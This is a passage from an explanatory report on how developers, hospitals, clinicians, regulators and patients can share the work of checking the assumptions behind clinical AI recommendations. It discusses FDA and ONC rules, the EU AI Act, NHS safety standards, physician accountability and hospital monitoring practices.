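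Chanda and colleagues found signs of this problem with sources. When physicians had answered wrongly and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 93 of 121 cases if they thought at least one citation supported it, but in only 17 of 50 if they thought none did. But the AI was right about 66% of the time even when most reviewers found no supporting citation. A failed source check is therefore a reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't show the advice is wrong.

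Overruling the AI can lead to a worse decision even when the doctor is careful. *AI Consilium* points out that in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors working with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. In Wang and colleagues' study, the system's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of physicians who used it. Both studies used written cases, so the doctors could not contribute what a patient would have told them. The results are a reason not to overrule the AI on instinct, but a doctor may still be right to overrule it because of a fact it didn't have.

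### Has any trial tested this?

No trial appears to have compared the full procedure or Kuo's framework with ordinary practice. Kuo calls his framework reproducible but reports no test of whether two clinicians would find the same premises in the same advice.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published bedside procedure to a premise check, taught in a 30-minute workshop for junior doctors at the Mayo Clinic. The doctors learned to rerun or rephrase the question, compare the answer with trusted sources, and then ask whether it suits the patient's circumstances and values, checking more thoroughly when the risk is higher. Rerunning the question can expose an unstable answer, but if the system's answers are always based on the assumption that the family can travel, it may give the same wrong advice every time.

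Before the workshop, 60% of survey respondents were confident that they could critically appraise AI output, compared with 80% afterwards. There were 53 responses before and 44 after, and the surveys were anonymous, so Stephenson and colleagues couldn't track individual doctors. They also didn't test whether the doctors found more errors. If the doctors became more confident without becoming better at checking, the workshop could have made them less safe.

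The nearest randomized evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, but it tested accuracy ratings and warning lights on written cases. A trial of premise checking could use actors, as Weiner's team did. Every premise should hold in some of the visits, so that researchers can also count how often the check leads doctors to reject good advice.

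## Who should verify which premise?

Different people know the facts needed to check a recommendation, and some of those people never meet the patient. In the invented case, the surgeon learned from the boy's parents that his father can't easily get a day off, but nobody in the room could have told her whether the AI system's developers had trained it on children.

Developers know which patients supplied the data, why they chose the label and how long the follow-up lasted. A hospital knows its patient population, its waiting lists and how its staff use the codes. The treating clinician can find out the patient's current condition. Only the patient can say whether she uses her drops and what she wants from treatment.

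A sensible starting rule is that whoever can establish a fact most easily should check it. A developer can count the children in the training data in minutes, whereas a surgeon could spend a week on the question without finding the answer. But the people who have the information sometimes have a reason not to look at it closely, so someone else should also check the important premises.

Developers may also misjudge what clinicians need to know. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output in their own work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this mismatch is, but they suggest how a developer could disclose a lot and still leave a doctor unsure what to ask the patient.

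### FDA's four criteria

In the United States, a developer's duties depend largely on whether its software is legally a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition in 2016. In guidance from January 2026, FDA explains how it interprets the four criteria that software must meet to be excluded:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
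2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations to consider and doesn't replace or direct their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in ways other than those FDA suggests. Software that advises patients or their families directly doesn't qualify for the exclusion.

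The fourth criterion comes closest to a premise check. To meet it, FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians:

- what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be
- how the developers built and validated it, in plain language, with enough about the data for a clinician to judge whether they represent her own patients
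- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values

One of FDA's examples is software that lists treatment options for kidney failure. It shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a guideline and indicates whether expected information was missing from the record. In a contrasting example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but they don't explain how the cases were distributed or which variables influenced the advice. FDA therefore considers it a device.

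Disclosure is thus one condition for staying outside device regulation, which gives developers a commercial reason to state their premises. But software can flag a missing value only if it is designed to check for it. If the glaucoma system's developers never planned to collect information about the drops, the system will report a complete record for a woman who stopped using them in March. FDA wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", and a careful developer might take that to include adherence. None of FDA's examples mentions adherence, although one treatment-planning example includes the patient's preferences.

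### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

Software that gives one specific directive normally fails the third criterion. Under the 2026 guidance, however, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy, called enforcement discretion, leaves the software's legal status unchanged.

| What the software does | How FDA treats it |
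|---|---|
| Lists treatment options for glaucoma in order of priority, using the diagnosis in the record | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Enforcement discretion |
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart and circulatory events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Enforcement discretion |
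| Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Sends an alert for possible sepsis or stroke | Device |

Whether only one option is appropriate can depend on a premise. A system that assumed the woman with glaucoma used her drops could present a six-month interval as the only appropriate option. Recommending six months if she uses them and a shorter interval if she doesn't would better fit the third criterion.

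FDA treats urgent decisions more strictly because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and because automation bias grows when people are rushed. The last example in the table appears to cover the kind of sepsis alerts discussed earlier. The reasoning is sound, but it implies that clinicians making non-urgent decisions do have time. That premise also needs checking in a clinic with 15-minute visits, and physicians in the trials described earlier missed planted errors even when there was no emergency.

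Classifying a product as a device doesn't settle the matter either, since Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only three of 1,357 AI devices to a trial of patient-centred outcomes. FDA review can establish that a product is acceptable for its intended use, but not that a particular clinic has an appointment free in three months.

### The label that American hospitals are about to lose

A second set of federal rules covers electronic health records. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool with certified software has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, a set often called a model card. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) lists some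 of these facts, including the intended use and patients, the known risks, the training data and inputs, and the process of external validation.

That duty ends on December 28, 2026, under ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. One revision drops the model cards and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, about $108 million a year, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

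*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an essay critical of the change, reports ONC's reasons for it. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

The first reason is probably true, but it doesn't account for who needed the cards. As some public commenters pointed out, the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. A committee deciding whether to switch on a sepsis score needs most of the 31 facts about it, while a doctor treating a patient has little use for them.

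The third reason leaves a gap, because much of the decision support inside health records falls outside FDA's device review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the nondiscrimination rule remains for such tools. This goes slightly too far, since a developer must still meet FDA's fourth criterion to stay outside device regulation, and the two lists overlap a good deal. But developers mostly judge for themselves whether they meet it, and no certification body checks the result. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it doesn't require them to check whether five years of follow-up is enough.

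A hospital can still get the information by requiring it in the purchase contract and asking for it again at every update, as the essay recommends. A large hospital group can insist on this. A 25-bed rural hospital that uses whatever AI tool comes with its record software has much less bargaining power.

The same essay describes Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorization, where a company decides whether Medicare should cover a treatment before the patient gets it. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human clinicians reviewed the rest. The reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Those 22 aren't necessarily AI errors, because the AI may have passed uncertain requests to a person as intended. Keeping a record of these reviews still matters because the companies earn part of their payment from savings on denied care.

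### Shared duties in Europe and England

European law assigns duties to both the company that supplies an AI system (the provider) and the organization that uses it (the deployer). The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs outside assessment, which covers much of the software that advises clinicians. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) sets out the provider's main duties. Providers must use training and test data that are relevant and representative for the intended purpose. They must also test and declare accuracy, manage risks continuously, give deployers the information they need to interpret the outputs, and keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

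A hospital, as the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant. It must also monitor the system and, if a serious risk appears, suspend its use and alert the provider. Under the Act, the people overseeing a system should be able to keep automation bias in mind.

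This division largely follows who holds the facts. Only the hospital can know whether its nurses record oxygen, but it has to be told how the provider chose its label. The Act takes effect in stages, however. Its rules for AI in medical devices were originally due to apply on August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. Most hospitals therefore can't yet rely on the Act to get this information from a supplier, although existing medical device law already applies.

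England's NHS has divided the work in a similar way for more than a decade. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organizations that deploy it. Each side appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. Each also keeps a hazard log of ways the software could harm a patient and writes a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

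A hazard log is a natural place to record a false premise. The glaucoma system's manufacturer could write: "Recommends an interval that is too long if the patient doesn't use her drops." The hospital could add how often patients in its clinic don't use their drops and who asks them about it. The standards don't require either side to look for premises specifically, so a log that lists only software faults and wrong outputs could omit the premise about the drops.

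### Is the physician responsible?

A clinician signs the prescription, whatever the developer discloses. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said that a physician who uses AI remains responsible for the decision and for any harm that follows. It also said that doctors should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected the AI's advice, because following it without a reason they could document may fall short of the standard of care.

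There is a good case for holding the clinician responsible for checking the assumptions behind an AI recommendation. The clinician is usually the last person who can stop a bad plan, and the only professional who has just spoken to the patient. If doctors could blame the software for wrongly assuming that a patient was taking his pills, they would have less reason to ask him. Medical boards also need a rule they can apply to individuals, and they have no power over software companies.

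The objection is that making doctors responsible for checking is fair and effective only if they can do it. Checking five premises for each of 20 patients, at 30 seconds per premise, would take a doctor 50 minutes a day, which clinics don't usually set aside. More time wouldn't help her check the label or the training data, because she has no access to them. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* likewise says that a "human in the loop" is insufficient if clinicians can't reliably detect errors, lack time to question the outputs or receive too many of them.

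The boards look to the doctor, and doctors in the Dutch interviews seem to have felt this. Mingels and Penders report that the clinicians largely delegated trust and accountability to institutions, but described limited legal and organizational support when they were uncertain or something went wrong.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, and uses "accountability vacuum" for duties that nobody has clearly assigned or that nobody carries out in practice. If the woman with glaucoma loses sight because her review came too late, each kind of responsibility raises a different question, and a clear answer to one doesn't settle the others. A court might ask who should compensate her, and a medical board might ask whether her doctor acted competently. The hospital has to ask why its clinic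 had no routine for checking adherence, and a regulator has to ask whether the manufacturer should have warned about it.

Medicine already divides responsibility for checking drugs. A doctor who prescribes penicillin has to ask about allergies, but nobody expects her to test the tablets for purity. The equivalent for AI would be to hold doctors responsible for premises about the patient, which they can check by asking, and developers and hospitals responsible for the rest. *From scanner to scalpel* similarly argues that governance should assign responsibilities at each stage of a system's life. The drug analogy is imperfect because a language model's assumptions can change from one answer to the next, while tablets from the same batch are all alike. A developer therefore can't certify those assumptions in advance, and doctors have to check more than they would with a risk score.

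### What hospitals do now

American hospitals have started to test predictive tools themselves, but unevenly. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that, in a 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals using such models had evaluated their accuracy on local data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. The shares may have risen since then. Hospitals reported these evaluations themselves, and "evaluated for accuracy" can mean anything from a careful study to a quick comparison with the supplier's figures. A premise check also covers more than accuracy and bias. A hospital could evaluate both without knowing whether its patients can attend the follow-up that a model triggers.

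Less is known about what happens after a system goes live. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight afterwards. Yesil, a physician who writes about medical AI, concludes that oversight ends as soon as the software goes live.

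That claim is stronger than the finding. A project can have oversight that its published study doesn't describe, especially if the study ended soon after launch, and 12 studies are a small sample of the hospitals that use AI. Yesil's short article also doesn't name the review. The result is still a warning, because researchers would normally want to report a formal oversight arrangement. If the finding holds up, clinicians mostly get to question a system's premises before anyone has seen the system fail.

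AHRQ recommends that institutions monitor performance in real use and compare it with the supplier's figures, define what counts as an AI-related safety event, and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published similar guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The two organizations advise hospitals to set up governance for AI, tell patients about its use where appropriate, assess risks and bias, train staff, monitor quality and report safety events confidentially. The guidance was voluntary, so hospitals could ignore it without losing accreditation.

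An adverse event caused by a false premise may not look like an AI failure to the staff who are supposed to report it. If a patient misses a review because she has no transport, the clinic will record a missed appointment. Someone would have to notice that the software had recommended a schedule she could not keep. A reporting form could prompt for this by asking whether the advice was wrong in itself or would have suited a patient in different circumstances.

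Patients can't currently fill the gap. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, notes in a white paper that clinical AI is often largely invisible to patients, which makes it hard for them to report problems. A woman who doesn't know that software suggested her six-month interval has no reason to mention her drops when the interval comes up. Telling her "the computer assumes you use these every day" would take a few seconds and might prompt her to say whether she does.

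### Independent laboratories or local tests?

Developers have an interest in good results, so some researchers want outsiders to do the testing. Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of health AI assurance laboratories in *JAMA* in 2024, with support from leading members of the Coalition for Health AI. Such a laboratory could test a product once on data its developer had never seen and publish the results for every hospital, including small ones that might otherwise never get independent evidence. It could also examine a label or time horizon with more expertise than most hospitals have and run the same counterfactual tests on competing products.

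Critics worry about who would run the laboratories. Large health systems and technology companies develop AI themselves, and a laboratory connected to them could end up judging their competitors. Fees from developers would create a different conflict, because a strict laboratory might lose customers to a lenient one.

More basically, a laboratory can't test how a system will work in a clinic it hasn't studied. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, warns regulators and buyers not to treat market authorisation as sufficient evidence that a system is safe and fits the local workflow. A laboratory's certificate isn't sufficient evidence either. In their work on targeted validation, Sperrin and colleagues argue that a model is valid only where someone has tested it, which points towards testing in each hospital.

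But local validation requires many patients. Suppose a sepsis model detects 60% of cases, and a small hospital has 40 cases a year. Even if the hospital finds that the model detected the expected 24, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. After a year, the hospital couldn't tell whether the model misses a quarter of its cases or more than half. A hospital with 400 cases a year could narrow the range to about 55% to 65%.

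Outside and local checks suit different premises, so both are needed. An outside laboratory can test the label, the training data and the model's response to changed facts, which are the same for every buyer. Each hospital has to check its own codes, capacity and patient attendance. These local checks often need fewer cases than validation does. For example, a small eye clinic can phone 30 patients to ask whether they still use their drops. If ten have stopped, the clinic has learned something important, even though the estimate is rough.

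### Trust as a set of testable promises

To connect the parties, Kelly proposes that a supplier make three explicit promises about a system and that the buyer use agreed evidence to judge whether the supplier is keeping them.

- *Reliability:* The predicted probabilities match what happens.
- *Scope and equity:* The supplier states which patients and settings the system is for, and performance holds up across groups within that scope.
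- *Shift and uncertainty:* When patients differ from those in the training data, the system becomes less certain and can refer the case to a person.

For each promise, the supplier produces the evidence. The hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it every year and whenever the model is updated or the mix of patients changes. A breach is a material departure from the performance measured when the hospital put the system into use. The response might be to recalibrate the model, investigate the cause, exclude a patient group or suspend use. Kelly also wants a model card that records the intended population and the assumptions about workflow, and the hospital can refuse to install the system until the card is satisfactory.

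Kelly illustrates the idea with PrISM, a prototype he helped develop for choosing initial treatments in online mental health care. It uses questionnaires and demographic data from 1,068 patients of a Danish national service. Its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about four percentage points on average. When Kelly added errors to the data, the model's accuracy stayed about the same, but its measure of uncertainty rose.

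Kelly suggests that such a system could decline to advise when its uncertainty exceeds a level that only 5% of validation patients reached. A hospital could track how often the system declines. If the rate rose from about 5% to 12%, the patients or the data would probably have changed, and somebody should find out how. The hospital could detect this without waiting for outcomes, which can take years.

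The proposal's main strength is that it specifies who acts and when, which a principle such as "AI should be trustworthy" does not. Kelly uses "contractual" to mean a professional agreement, not a legal one. That agreement doesn't determine who pays if a patient is harmed, so a hospital that wants the promises to be legally binding would have to put them in its purchase contract.

Other difficulties are practical. Few of the measures have an accepted threshold, so each hospital would have to choose its own. Kelly gives a statistically significant rise in calibration error as an example of a breach. A very large hospital could then be in breach over a trivial change, while a small one might miss a serious decline because it had too few patients. The supplier also produces the evidence that the hospital verifies, and a hospital without a statistician may be able to confirm only that it received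 the documents. The PrISM example comes from a reanalysis of existing data, so it doesn't show whether the arrangement would work in a hospital.

The three promises also leave out most of the premises in this field. A model can be perfectly calibrated to a label that measures the wrong thing, and a fact missing from the record won't raise its uncertainty. The promises don't cover whether the clinic can deliver the plan or whether the patient wants it.

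A hospital could add its own promise for these, such as "At least 80% of patients given a six-month interval attend within seven months." The outpatient manager would check the booking system every quarter, and if attendance fell below 80%, the clinic would find out why before continuing to use the interval. This promise should bind the hospital rather than the supplier, because only the hospital can offer more appointments or pay for transport.

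### A possible division of the work

The table below synthesizes the rules, proposals and evidence described so far. No regulator has adopted this allocation, and no trial has tested it. The first verifier is the party best placed to establish whether the premise is true. The second has a different source of information or a different interest, so that it won't simply repeat the first one's mistake.

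| Premise | First verifier | Second verifier | Evidence owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data include patients like ours | Developer | Hospital | Numbers by age, sex and care setting, compared with the hospital's own |
| The label measures what matters | Developer | Regulator or independent laboratory | The reason for choosing it, and a test against an outcome that doesn't depend on it |
| The time horizon and the guidelines are suitable and current | Developer | Hospital specialists | Length of follow-up, dates of the data and guidelines, and a log of updates |
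| Codes and terms mean the same here | Hospital | Developer | Operational definitions, and a sample of translated records compared with the originals |
| The clinic can deliver the plan | Hospital | Clinician | Waiting times, drug stocks and attendance by travel distance |
| The plan suits the patient's stage of development | Clinician | Pharmacist or specialist | Current weight, height, organ function or frailty, as the decision requires |
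| The patient will follow the plan | Clinician, by asking the patient | Pharmacist | The patient's own account, with refill records or a drug test if much depends on it |
| The system favours suitable outcomes by default | Developer | Independent laboratory | Recommendations for the same cases with different patient wishes |
| The plan serves what this patient wants | Patient | Clinician | A recorded statement of which outcome matters most to her |

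The patient is listed as a verifier in only one row, but two others depend on what she tells people. She can't do her part unless someone explains what the plan assumes in words she understands. A parent or carer would have to answer for a young child or a person with advanced dementia, and may have different wishes from the patient.

Small hospitals would have the most trouble following this table, which gives the hospital a role in four of its nine rows. A rural hospital may have one person who looks after all its software. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) acknowledges that smaller organizations may need to set up their own governance for AI, but they would still need staff to run it. Several small hospitals could share a clinical safety officer and pool their results, provided their patients and clinics are similar enough.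 A hospital that still can't check a system's main premises could limit the system to advice that is easy to reverse.

Hospitals, clinics and clinicians can have conflicts of interest, as developers do. A hospital that has spent millions on a system has a reason to find that it works, and some hospitals also sell or license AI that they developed. A clinic paid per visit might be slow to question a schedule with too many visits. The clinician has an interest too, since admitting that she never asked about the drops could expose her to blame. An independent second verifier helps only if it can get the data and the first verifier isn't paying it.

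Having two verifiers can also make each less careful. If a developer and a hospital would each catch 70% of false premises and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would catch 91% (1 − 0.3²). But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 40%, together they would catch 64% (1 − 0.6²), which is less than one careful verifier would catch alone. To prevent this, the second verifier should collect its own evidence before seeing the first one's conclusion, as the surgeon does when she writes her plan before opening the AI's.

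No one is clearly responsible for checking some premises. A developer may update a model the week after a hospital finishes testing it, or a clinic may move to a building with no bus stop. In the boy's case, the booking office knew that he had missed a review and his parents knew why, but neither had any reason to tell the developer that the three-month schedule was failing. Each hospital would need a named person to receive reports of such problems, with the authority to change how the system is used, and a supplier obliged to respond to that person.
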